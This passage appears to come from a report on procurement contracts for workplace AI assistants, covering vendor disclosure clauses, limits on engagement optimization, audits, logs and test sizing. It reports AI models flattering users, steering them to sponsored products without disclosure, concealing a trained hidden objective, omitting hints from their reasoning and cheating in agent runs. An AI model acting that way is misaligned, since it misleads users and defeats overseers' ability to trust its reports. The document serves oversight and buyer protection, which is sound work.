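1. The vendor must identify the document that states how the model should behave. It must provide every system prompt that affects recommendations, refusals or assessments of the user's work.
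2. The vendor must state whether each of the following influenced the training of the model or the choice of which version to release, and whether that influence was major or minor: users' ratings; frequency or length of use; sales, upgrades or renewals; scores from automated graders; scores from paid reviewers.
3. The vendor must disclose any commercial interest, advertising arrangement or endorsement that could affect the assistant's answers and that it knows of or could discover by reasonable inquiry.
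4. The vendor must provide its most recent tests of whether the assistant behaves as the document in paragraph 1 describes, including the failures that the tests found.
5. If another company holds an answer, the vendor must obtain a signed statement from that company. If it cannot, it must answer "unknown" and provide its request and any reply.
6. The vendor may restrict the exact text of system prompts and the details of its tests to a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. It may not withhold its answers under paragraphs 2 and 3, and the buyer may share those answers with its staff.
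7. The vendor must give complete answers before the buyer signs, and must correct them before making any change that would render them false.

The buyer should also label these duties as material, as M-26-04 advises for its own requirements, so that the buyer can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a false answer.

Paragraph 6 is there because vendors will certainly object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The objection has some merit. A competitor could copy a carefully written system prompt in minutes, and a detailed account of the filters would help people get around them. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) mentions a trade-secret exception for the documentation duties in the GSA clause. A general exception would defeat the purpose, because the vendor would decide what counted as secret, and several FactSheets show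 how readily vendors use the word "proprietary".

The answers in paragraph 2 are less sensitive than vendors may suggest. A competitor would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that user ratings had a major influence on training, because it would still lack the ratings, the code and the exact weights of the signals. If a vendor says that even a yes or no would harm its business, that refusal is useful information for the buyer.

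Confidentiality disadvantages employees. GSA's March draft barred the government from disclosing contractors' documents unless the law required it. Under such a rule, the employer could know that the assistant favours certain products while the employee relying on its advice does not. The clause therefore lets the buyer pass on to employees the answers about rewards and commercial interests, and keeps only the detail private.

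Disclosure is harder to get from resellers, because a company that rents its model may not know what the developer rewarded in training. BSA, a trade association for software companies, told GSA that the draft clause should apply only to developers, because service providers that do not run custom systems for the government "will unlikely be able to comply". Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also releases models, argued nearly the opposite. Its executive Bruce Andrews, quoted by Will, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

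Each position relieves someone of the duty to disclose, and a government that accepted both would have no one to ask what the assistant is optimized for. GSA's final clause applies to whoever handles the data. That makes sense for protecting confidential records but not for disclosing objectives, because the developer that knows the objectives may never handle those records.

Paragraph 5 shows the buyer what a reseller doesn't know, although it does not solve this problem. If the buyer counts the answers when it compares bids, a reseller that must write "unknown" beside every question about rewards is at a disadvantage against one that has persuaded its developer to answer. If all the bidders depend on the same developer, they will all write "unknown", and the buyer has to accept not knowing, approach the developer itself or choose another model.

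The closed questions can also produce answers that are true but misleading. A developer might train a grader to predict which answers will bring users back, then report that it used an automated grader and did not use usage data directly. The buyer could ask what each grader scores and what data went into it, but no list of questions can cover every indirect use of usage data. A false "no" is also difficult to detect, because the buyer sees only the product's behaviour, which many kinds of training could have produced.

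Only paragraph 4 bears on the learned objective, and it relies on tests that the vendor designed. The vendor might honestly report that its assistant follows the specification in 98% of test conversations without knowing whether the same holds in an office where nobody is scoring the answers. Releasing every technical detail would not settle that question. GSA defines a "fully open" model as one whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all public. A buyer of such a model could study exactly how the developer trained it, but would still have to run the assistant on the kind of work the buyer's staff do to find out what it had learned.

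## Whether a contract can limit engagement optimization and commercial steering

A buyer may want to forbid the practice if it learns that usage or sales shaped its assistant. Engagement optimization means training or designing a product to increase how much people use it, whether or not the use helps them. A ban is hard to write because engagement can affect an assistant at several points, and engagement data often has legitimate uses.

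### How engagement enters the product

Engagement can shape the model itself, through users' ratings in training or through a decision to release whichever version people return to most.

A vendor can also raise usage without changing the model. For example, it could use the system prompt to make the assistant end every answer by offering to do more. The offer helps if the employee has forgotten a step, but it is a nuisance when the task is finished.

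Per-user licences also give vendors a reason to increase use. The vendor wants the employer to renew every seat, and employers often check who has been using the seats before deciding which to keep. An employer that does this sets an engagement target for the vendor, perhaps without noticing.

Advertising gives companies another reason to prolong conversations, because each extra message is another place for an ad. Anthropic argued in *Claude is a space to think* that even ads displayed separately from the answers would give companies an incentive to increase time spent and return visits, although the most useful exchange may be short.

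### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

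OpenAI relied on user approval again when it decided whether to release the update. It tried the new version on a small group of users and got good results from their ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression, and it released the update.

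A clause that barred the thumbs-up signal would therefore not have affected the release decision, in which OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user tests look good. A buyer could ask for the same commitment in writing.

In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That helps only if OpenAI measures satisfaction well. If it counts people as satisfied because they keep using the product, it is still measuring engagement, just over a longer period.

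### Sycophancy without approval signals

Banning approval signals would probably not be enough to prevent sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training, measuring how often the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and flattered people who asked for personal advice.

Even before they were trained to follow instructions, the models gave up correct answers under pressure in 59% to 78% of cases. Developers next train a model on example answers, then on preferences, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. After training on the examples alone, every model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

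These models are small, and their developers trained them on published datasets, so the study cannot show what feedback from a live product adds. Later training also mattered in some cases. One model's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% after training on example answers to 93.5% in the finished version. A contract's ban on rewards should therefore extend to the choice of example answers, and the buyer also needs a test that detects sycophancy whatever its cause.

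In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) provide recent figures for large commercial models. A simulated user sent each assistant five messages and received five replies, adapting the pressure to what the assistant wrote. In one example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. The assistant fails if it first explains that nothing proves intent, then calls the delay deliberate because the team lead insists.

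Failure rates for eight models ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Rates in everyday use are presumably lower, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures and, where they could, kept those that another model had failed. The timing of the failures is more useful to a buyer, because 94% of those the scoring model cited came after the first reply, and a single-question test would miss nearly all of them.

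An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, to 3.1% in GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also made the models colder. In scenarios testing whether the assistant acknowledged what the user had shared, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% without making it colder than before, although the researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules. Vendors can evidently reduce sycophancy substantially without retraining, and employers that can add their own instructions could try the same.

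Sycophancy may be somewhat less common at work. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models and found that many were less sycophantic about work conflicts than about personal ones.

Sycophancy also does not necessarily lead people to worse decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks such as allocating investments and forecasting the stock market. Their assistant offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet conversations with it moved people away from that leaning on average. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by a small amount (0.12 standard deviations), probably because it still supplied useful information.

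Participants also found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which counts against the theory that engagement drives sycophancy. But the people who tried the GPT-4o update liked it, so the relationship probably depends on the product and how much flattery it already contains. A buyer should treat sycophancy and engagement as separate problems, because a vendor could fix one without fixing the other.

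### Favouring sponsors and the maker's products

Commercial steering doesn't require a change in training and can work through the system prompt alone. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to suggest, but not require, that a travel assistant favour certain airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the assistant could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

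Models that rarely steered users did not always disclose sponsorship. In a related experiment, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it in 98% of the relevant cases, and GPT-5.1 in 89%. The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed wealthy (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). An employee choosing software with the company's money may be treated more like the wealthy users.

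Vendors have since replaced many of these models. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten open models, including two released after the original models, and found an average rate of 46.9%. The rate fell to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Employers could teach staff to do this at almost no cost, but it protects only employees who think to ask.

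The evidence that assistants favour their own makers is weaker. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. This doesn't show that an assistant would recommend the wrong survey tool, but it does suggest that the preference might appear without any instruction, in which case a vendor could truthfully deny having asked for it.

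Some researchers are designing ads that form part of the answer. *LLM-Auction* (2025) evaluates its auction with simulated clicks, which come from a second model that plays the user, reads the answer and reports which ads it would click. A contract that forbade the use of "click data" might not cover a simulation that involves no real user. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asks people to compare ads on several questions, including which they would be more likely to click and which feels more trustworthy. A vendor that optimized only for clicks could end up with ads that people trust less.

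### What business plans promise about advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had extended them to Britain, Japan, Brazil and other countries by August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear only on the Free and Go plans. An employee who uses a free personal account for work may therefore see ads based partly on the conversation's topic, while a colleague on the company's plan sees none.

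| Vendor | Promise | Where the promise appears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No ads on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, or on Plus and Pro | Help page and public announcement |
| Anthropic | No ads beside conversations with Claude, no influence from advertisers on answers, and no product placements that users did not ask for | Public statement |
| Microsoft | No use of customer data for advertising or similar commercial purposes, unless the customer instructs it | Data protection addendum to the contract, April 2025 edition |

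Microsoft's promise is the firmest because it is part of the customer's agreement. Microsoft (2025) also agrees not to change the addendum during a subscription, although new features can come with new terms. But the promise restricts how Microsoft uses data, and would not clearly forbid showing ads or recommending other Microsoft products without using customer data. The addendum also lets Microsoft compile statistics from customers' data, without reading the content, to calculate employees' commissions and partners' incentives, so a salesperson could earn more when the customer's staff use the product more.

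Anthropic wrote that it would be transparent about its reasons if it ever had to revisit its decision, which implies that the decision could change. OpenAI wrote in *Ads in ChatGPT*, "We don't optimize for time spent". A vendor can rewrite a help page at any time, and time spent is only one measure of engagement. A buyer that relies on either promise should copy it into the contract and add return visits, message counts and renewals to the measures the vendor agrees not to optimize for.

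Whether a feature has been released also matters. Under Google's Workspace terms of July 2026, Google may use customer data from pre-release features to develop and improve those features and any Google products used with them. Government customers may ordinarily put only test data into such features, and a private employer could impose the same rule on itself.

### The nearest existing limits

The draft clause that GSA circulated in March 2026 forbade contractors from using government data to train AI models for other customers, or to inform their "advertising, marketing, sales, monetization, strategy, operations or other business decisions". This ban is broader than Microsoft's promise and would stop a vendor from studying an agency's prompts to decide what to sell it next. However, the clause does not mention engagement, and its definitions do not rule out optimizing for it.

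The draft did not count technical data, such as token counts (a measure of how much text a model processes), as government data if it contained no government content or "usage context". A vendor could argue that conversation length belongs in this category. The draft also barred vendors from improving their systems with feedback that included government data and confidential information. A thumbs-up alone contains neither, and OpenAI added this kind of signal to GPT-4o.

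A more basic problem is that these rules protect only the buyer's data. A developer can follow them fully and still supply an agency with a model it trained on the approval of millions of consumers.

School contracts often bar targeted advertising, and California law has prohibited it for online school services since 2016. A school may also get a limit on advertising through the vendor's general terms. For example, a March 2025 agreement in a US registry of student-data contracts attaches Microsoft's addendum. But a ban on targeting does not cover an assistant that recommends its maker's software to every pupil alike.

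Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, deal with engagement more directly. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would also have made operators take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that duty before passing the bill. The law excludes bots used only for productivity or a business's operations, so it would not normally cover a workplace assistant.

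None of these texts limits engagement optimization in a workplace product. A buyer that wants such a limit would have to write it.

### Why a cap on usage fails

The simplest limit would be a cap on usage growth, but the same growth can be good or bad for employees. Suppose an employee brings the assistant 20 tasks a week that would each take 30 minutes without it. After an update, messages per user rise by a quarter. The table shows two hypothetical explanations.

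| | Before the update | The assistant helps with more tasks | The assistant prolongs each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per week | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Messages per task | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Messages per week | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Minutes per task | 18 | 18 | 21 |
| Minutes saved per week | 240 | 300 | 180 |

A cap of 90 messages a week would treat the two updates alike, although one saves the employee an extra hour and the other wastes an hour. The vendor could also meet the cap by making the assistant less useful, or by putting the same padding into fewer, longer answers.

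Limiting messages per task would separate these two cases but fail in others. For example, asking which year's figures the employee means adds a message but makes the report correct. The buyer can only tell whether an extra message was useful by looking at the finished work and the time it took.

### A model engagement clause

The clause below therefore lets employees use the assistant as much as they like. It restricts what the vendor may aim for and adds a test of the work the assistant helps produce.

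1. "Engagement measure" means the number, length or frequency of sessions or messages, return visits, clicks, purchases, upgrades and renewals. It includes any prediction or simulation of these.
2. The vendor must not use an engagement measure to reward the model or to select its training examples. It may use users' ratings to find faults, but not as a reward.
3. The vendor must not treat a rise in an engagement measure or in users' ratings as a reason to release a new version. It must not release to the buyer any version that fails the test in paragraph 6.
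4. No system prompt, default or design feature may prolong a finished task or favour a product because the vendor or its partners profit from it. Users must be able to turn off offers of further help.
5. The vendor must not show advertising or sponsored content to users. It must not use their conversations, ratings or usage records to sell them or the buyer other products, or to calculate sales commissions.
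6. Before each release, the vendor must run the old and new versions on the office tasks in the annex, including conversations in which the user pushes back without giving new evidence. The new version must not perform worse, beyond the margins in the annex, on correctness of the finished work, time to completion, resistance to unsupported pressure, acknowledgement of the user's concerns or neutrality between products.
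7. If a version fails, the buyer may keep the old one. If the vendor cannot provide it, the buyer may suspend use and withhold the fees for that period.

The phrase "prediction or simulation" in paragraph 1 covers both the artificial users in *LLM-Auction* and graders that predict return visits. Paragraph 2 allows some use of ratings because, as OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down often reveals a fault.

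To comply with paragraph 6, the vendor has to run the old and new versions side by side for a time. GSA's March draft contained a useful precedent, which required contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to a replacement model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. The measure of acknowledgement is included because of the coldness that Pulipaka and colleagues observed. Without that measure, a vendor could pass by making the assistant curt.

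The annex should contain the test's code, prompts and scoring instructions, because a description leaves too much open. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt the flight experiment from its published description, they first measured a sponsorship rate of 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%. They had given the model that scored the answers too little room to finish its reasoning, so it returned blanks. A vendor free to word the prompts could also make the test easier to pass. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user puts a claim as a question instead of an assertion.

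If these terms had covered the GPT-4o update, paragraph 2 would have barred the new reward signal, paragraph 3 would have stopped OpenAI from relying on the good user ratings, and paragraph 6 would have required the sycophancy test that OpenAI did not have. Paragraph 6 matters most if Yang and colleagues are right about where sycophancy begins, because it applies regardless of what the vendor rewarded.

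Paragraph 2 is the hardest to obtain because a change in training usually affects every customer. A buyer that cannot get it could drop it and keep the other paragraphs, which a vendor can mostly meet through its system prompts, its sales practices and its choice of which version each customer receives.

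## Whether buyers can verify behaviour through audits and logs

Under the engagement clause above, the vendor runs the tests and reports the results. A buyer that wants to verify those results needs its own access, and the kind of access determines which faults it can find.

### Grades of access

| Access | What it can show about loyalty to the user | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The rules the vendor has set and the faults it admits | Whether the product follows the rules |
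| Queries to the live product | How the assistant answers the questions the tester thought to ask | Why it answers that way, and how it behaves elsewhere |
| Logs | What the assistant did in real work, such as which files it opened and which requests it refused | Whether a better answer was available |
| Training records | Which ratings, examples and graders the developer used, and how much each counted | What the model learned from them |
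| Weights | Internal patterns linked to flattery or a hidden aim | The vendor's system prompt, filters and settings, which are outside the model |

The kind of access a buyer needs depends on the fault it suspects. If the vendor's system prompt favours the vendor's own products, the weights won't reveal it, but a paired test on the live product could. If employees think managers are reading their conversations, they need a log of who opened them. Queries can establish that an assistant flatters users, but only training records can show whether the developer rewarded it for doing so.

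A large record of results is not enough to explain them, as the auditors of Barcelona's job-matching service found when they could not see the platform's ranking method.

In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send queries miss too much. These auditors cannot test the parts of a system separately, so a filter may hide a fault in the underlying model. They also have to guess which queries will make the model misbehave, while auditors with access to the model's weights can calculate which changes to a query are likely to do so. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, code and internal test results.

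An experiment the next year supported them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring models used in training would reward, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated it. The three with access to the weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence about what queries can reveal. But the hidden aim closely resembles the fault that buyers of workplace assistants have most trouble detecting, a habit of pleasing whoever grades the answers.

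Few employers will get the weights of a leading commercial model, so a realistic plan is for them to obtain documents, queries and logs directly and have an outside auditor examine the training records.

### Testing and tracing under the GSA clause

The GSA clause gives federal agencies rights to queries and logs. GSA kept most of the relevant provisions from its March draft but weakened some of the wording.

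| Provision | March 2026 draft | October 2026 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests | The agency may run automated tests at any time with its own questions; the contractor must provide the tools | The right remains; the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Notice of harmful changes | Within seven calendar days of identifying the change | The same |
| Traceable steps | The system must summarize its steps, its choice of model and its sources | The same subjects, but only where the system performs and records them |
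| 90-day log retention | Applies after a security incident involving government data | Not mentioned in Zava's account of the clause |

The October column draws on reports by Will and on *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), in which a technology blogger describes the clause from a private buyer's point of view.

#### Automated tests

The agency may test the system "as deployed and configured" for its users, with every prompt and filter in place. Zava noted that a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show the behaviour of the service that staff actually use, and advised buyers to try out the testing arrangement during the pilot.

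Under the clause, testing can cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses, so an agency could test whether the assistant favours its maker's software. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. She wanted requirements that contractors and reasonably educated members of the public could understand. A test for commercial steering is easier to define, but the agency should still define it in the order, because otherwise a contractor could dispute any result.

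Under the March draft, the government did not have to show contractors its test questions. Secrecy makes it harder for a vendor to train its model on the questions, but it also prevents the vendor from checking whether the test was fair. GSA's June revision was a reasonable compromise. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the government could test without warning and keep its questions secret, but it had to reveal them if it cited biased AI as the basis for action against the contractor. A private buyer could copy this rule and apply it to every kind of failure.

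The agency can test the model, but the contract doesn't require the model to reach a particular score. The contractor only has to make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy, so a poor score does not by itself prove a breach. The agency can still suspend use of the model, but a buyer without that power should write a minimum score into the contract.

#### Notice of changes

The seven-day notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects it found. But as Zava pointed out, the period begins when the contractor identifies the problem, so buyers get no advance warning. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. Under this rule, a contractor could have reported the fault on time after the update had been withdrawn. A contractor that never tests for sycophancy may never identify the problem.

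Planned replacements allow more time. Like the March draft, the October clause requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts to run major versions side by side for 30 days. But if another company controls the retirement of the old model, the contractor only has to give notice within five business days of learning about it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available.

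In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on the same day. A buyer that relied on that dashboard to compare models would have had to spend part of the notice period rebuilding its tests, so it is safer to keep the questions and scoring method in a form that works with any vendor's product.

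#### Traceable steps

Under the October clause, an agency can obtain a summary of the system's recorded actions, its choice of model, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The contractor must make this available through a documented interface, including an audit trail for administrators. In March, GSA also wanted the summary to appear in the user interface where applicable, which would have let employees read it themselves. Zava mentions no such requirement in the final text. If a required capability doesn't exist when the contract is awarded, the contractor may offer an interim substitute while working on it.

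The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, wrote in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate or use other companies' models. It warned that these contractors can't compel a developer to disclose intermediate steps, and that audit logging also depends on the developer's cooperation. An agency that buys through such a contractor may therefore receive a log that covers the contractor's software but not the model's processing.

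GSA states in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This caution is justified, because an earlier Anthropic study that put hints in questions found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used a hint without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Many newer models show customers only a summary of that written reasoning, so buyers see even less of how the model reached its answer.

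Explanations can still be useful as evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) judges a model's explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs, and argues that such explanations do help. A buyer could apply this test to the survey tool. If the assistant says it chose a tool because of its price, the tester can raise the price and ask again. If the assistant still recommends the tool, price was probably not the main reason, and the tester should try changing the maker's name.

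### A log that can settle a complaint

Suppose an employee complains in June that the assistant steered the team towards the vendor's survey tool in January. To investigate, the employer needs to know which model answered, what instructions it had and what it read. The table below compares a record containing those details with the audit record for Microsoft 365 Copilot, in the format Microsoft documented in 2025.

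| Field | What to record | What it helps establish | Copilot's audit record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version that answered, including any switch between models | Whether the answers changed after an update | Has a place for details of the model |
| System prompt version | A code identifying the vendor's instructions, and another for the employer's | Whether an instruction could explain the answer, and whose it was | No documented field |
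| Sources retrieved | Every file, message and web page opened, and which ones the answer cited | Whether the answer relied on the vendor's sales pages | Lists files and other items the assistant accessed |
| Actions taken | Each use of a tool, its result and whether the user approved it | Whether the assistant went beyond the request | Covers some actions, such as reading or changing a file |
| Refusals | The filter or instruction that stopped or redirected the answer, and who set it | Whether the vendor or the employer withheld help | Flags some security and policy blocks, but has no general field for the reason |

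Each record also needs a time and a conversation number so that an investigator can put events in order. Microsoft stores the text of Copilot prompts and answers in the user's mailbox, not in the audit record, so an investigator has to match two sets of records. OpenAI and Anthropic offer enterprise customers interfaces for exporting conversations and account activity to their own archives. Vendors built such exports mainly for security work and legal searches, where it matters who shared which file, but a complaint about steering depends much more on the instructions behind the answer.

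The vendor can fill in the system prompt field without revealing secret text by giving each record a hash of the prompt, a short string of characters that changes whenever the text does. The buyer can then see which day the instructions changed. A reviewer who has read the prompt under a confidentiality agreement can recompute the hash and confirm that the vendor showed them the version in use.

With this field, buyers can detect steering from ordinary use. Suppose the vendor's tool made up 40% of the assistant's software recommendations before a prompt change and 55% after. About 170 recommendations from each period would usually be enough to rule out chance. The increase could still come from a change in what staff were asking for, so the buyer would also need to test the same requests with both prompts.

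Vendors may argue that some of these fields belong to them. The Coalition asked GSA to let contractors keep telemetry, security logs and platform metadata that contain no government data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final definition of government-owned outputs excludes "technical system-level generated information". A model version or prompt hash could easily count as such information. A buyer should therefore list the fields by name in the contract and state that the buyer may export and keep them, regardless of who owns them.

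The format of exported records also matters, and GSA's March draft has good wording for an export clause. It required tools for exporting conversations, uploaded documents and other content in open, machine-readable formats, with enough structure to rebuild the links between them in another system. Without those links, the buyer might receive a list of answers and a list of sources but be unable to match them.

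In the March draft, GSA's 90-day retention rule applied only to security incidents. It required contractors to preserve relevant logs, disk images and other traces for at least 90 days after an incident so that law enforcement could investigate. It did not cover flattery or biased recommendations. Jenner & Block reported that the rule was unchanged in June, but an agency should check the October text before relying on it. An employee who complains about an answer five months later would need a different rule in any case. The buyer could keep the fields in the table until the period for bringing claims has passed, and delete the text of conversations much sooner to protect employees' privacy.

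### How many runs a test needs

A clean result from a small test is weak evidence. Suppose a tester asks the assistant to judge 300 poor drafts and it flatters none of the writers. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives this upper limit approximately, so 30 runs without a failure would rule out only rates above about 10%.

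A 1% rate of bad answers can matter in a large office. If 1,000 employees each ask the assistant 20 questions a day, it will give 200 bad answers a day.

Comparing two versions takes many more runs. A standard formula for the number needed per version is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The figure 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, which is about 2,300 runs.

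| Failure rates to distinguish | Approximate runs per version |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 26.2% and 64.4% (the lowest and highest sycophancy rates that Pulipaka and colleagues found) | 25 |

A buyer can therefore spot a very sycophantic product in an afternoon, but will struggle to notice when a good one becomes slightly worse. If a buyer tests each version 300 times, then in about one in five comparisons a version with a 2% failure rate will produce no more failures than one with a 1% rate.

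These figures hold only if the runs are independent. Many tests repeat a small set of questions, and an assistant that flatters the author of a report once will often flatter the same author again, so a new question usually adds more information than a repeat. For example, 300 runs made up of 30 questions asked ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between repeats of a question, give about as much information as 55 independent runs. A clean result would then rule out only rates above about 5%.

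Scoring errors also increase the number of test runs needed. If an automated grader wrongly marks 2% of good answers as failures, true failure rates of 1% and 2% will appear as about 3% and 4%. The tester then needs about 5,500 runs per version to tell them apart, instead of 2,300. People can remove most of these errors by reading the flagged answers, which are only a few percent of the total.

Completing 2,300 runs on each model within the GSA clause's 30-day window for a major version change would take about 150 conversations a day. A program can do that easily, but a person who spent three minutes on each conversation would need 230 hours, so buyers need the right to automated testing to make use of the window.

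The contract also has to specify whether an inconclusive test counts for or against the vendor. If a new version fails only when the results show it is worse, the vendor benefits from a small test, because small tests seldom produce conclusive results. The buyer can instead require the vendor to show, with 95% confidence, that any increase in failures is smaller than an agreed margin. An inconclusive test then counts against the new version, which gives the vendor a reason to pay for more runs.

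### Comparing cheating rates before signing

Published tests can spare a buyer some of this effort. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The results matter to employees because faked work can do more harm than an admitted failure.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
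|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the first three models and the last two is large enough that a buyer whose vendor proposes to run an agent on Gemini 3.8 Flash could reasonably ask for another model, or for evidence that the vendor's own safeguards reduce the rate.

Buyers should treat the smaller differences with more caution. If runs were independent, distinguishing 0.8% from 4.1% would take about 340 runs per model, and distinguishing 4.1% from 8.0% would take about 580. But with 25 scenarios of equal size, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. An employer whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than the average suggests, while others might see none. Buyers should therefore ask for results by scenario,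 as well as the total, before signing.

A low cheating rate also does not guarantee candour. Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate in Pulipaka and colleagues' test, but its successor, Grok 4.7, cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs. The tests used different versions and scenarios, so the results do not show that Grok became less loyal. They do mean that a buyer needs separate evidence on each fault.

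Gray Swan's figures also describe models alone, whereas a workplace assistant adds a vendor's prompts, filters and tools. A buyer could use the figures to draw up a shortlist, then test each finalist on its own office tasks. It could also ask the winning vendor to commit in the contract that the product will do no worse than the published rate on the same scenarios.

### Outside auditors

An auditor can examine material that a vendor would never give to every customer. It could use the training records to check the vendor's answers under the disclosure clause, such as a denial that usage data influenced training. The auditor could then tell buyers whether each answer was true without revealing the data, the code or the weight of each signal. One audit could serve all the developer's customers.

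The audit right in the European model clauses works best when the supplier trained the AI model. If the supplier rents the model from another developer, an auditor may interview the supplier's staff without meeting anyone who knows what the training rewarded. The buyer then needs the developer to agree to admit an auditor, and the supplier should obtain that agreement before the sale.

Some developers will soon have outside auditors anyway. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The dates put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. (The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI.)

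The accord could help buyers, but the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. The first auditors may therefore have to agree the scope of their work before they know what they are supposed to check. A company could meet the hiring deadline with a narrow audit that covers dangerous capabilities but not commercial steering.

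Microsoft is not among the six companies. Copilot relies partly on OpenAI's models, so an audit of OpenAI might cover how those models are trained, but not necessarily the system prompt, filters and defaults that Microsoft adds. An employer buying Copilot would need a separate commitment for those.

The auditors will also work for the companies they audit, which gives them the reason for leniency that Coglianese and Lampmann described. The buyer can reduce this problem without paying for a full audit. It could require the vendor to name the auditor, state the auditor's access and fee, and provide the findings about the product being bought. It could also ask for the right to submit a few questions. For a workplace assistant, the most useful questions would be whether the answers in the disclosure clause are true, whether the prompt hashes in the log match the prompts in use, and whether the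 vendor's reported test results include every run.

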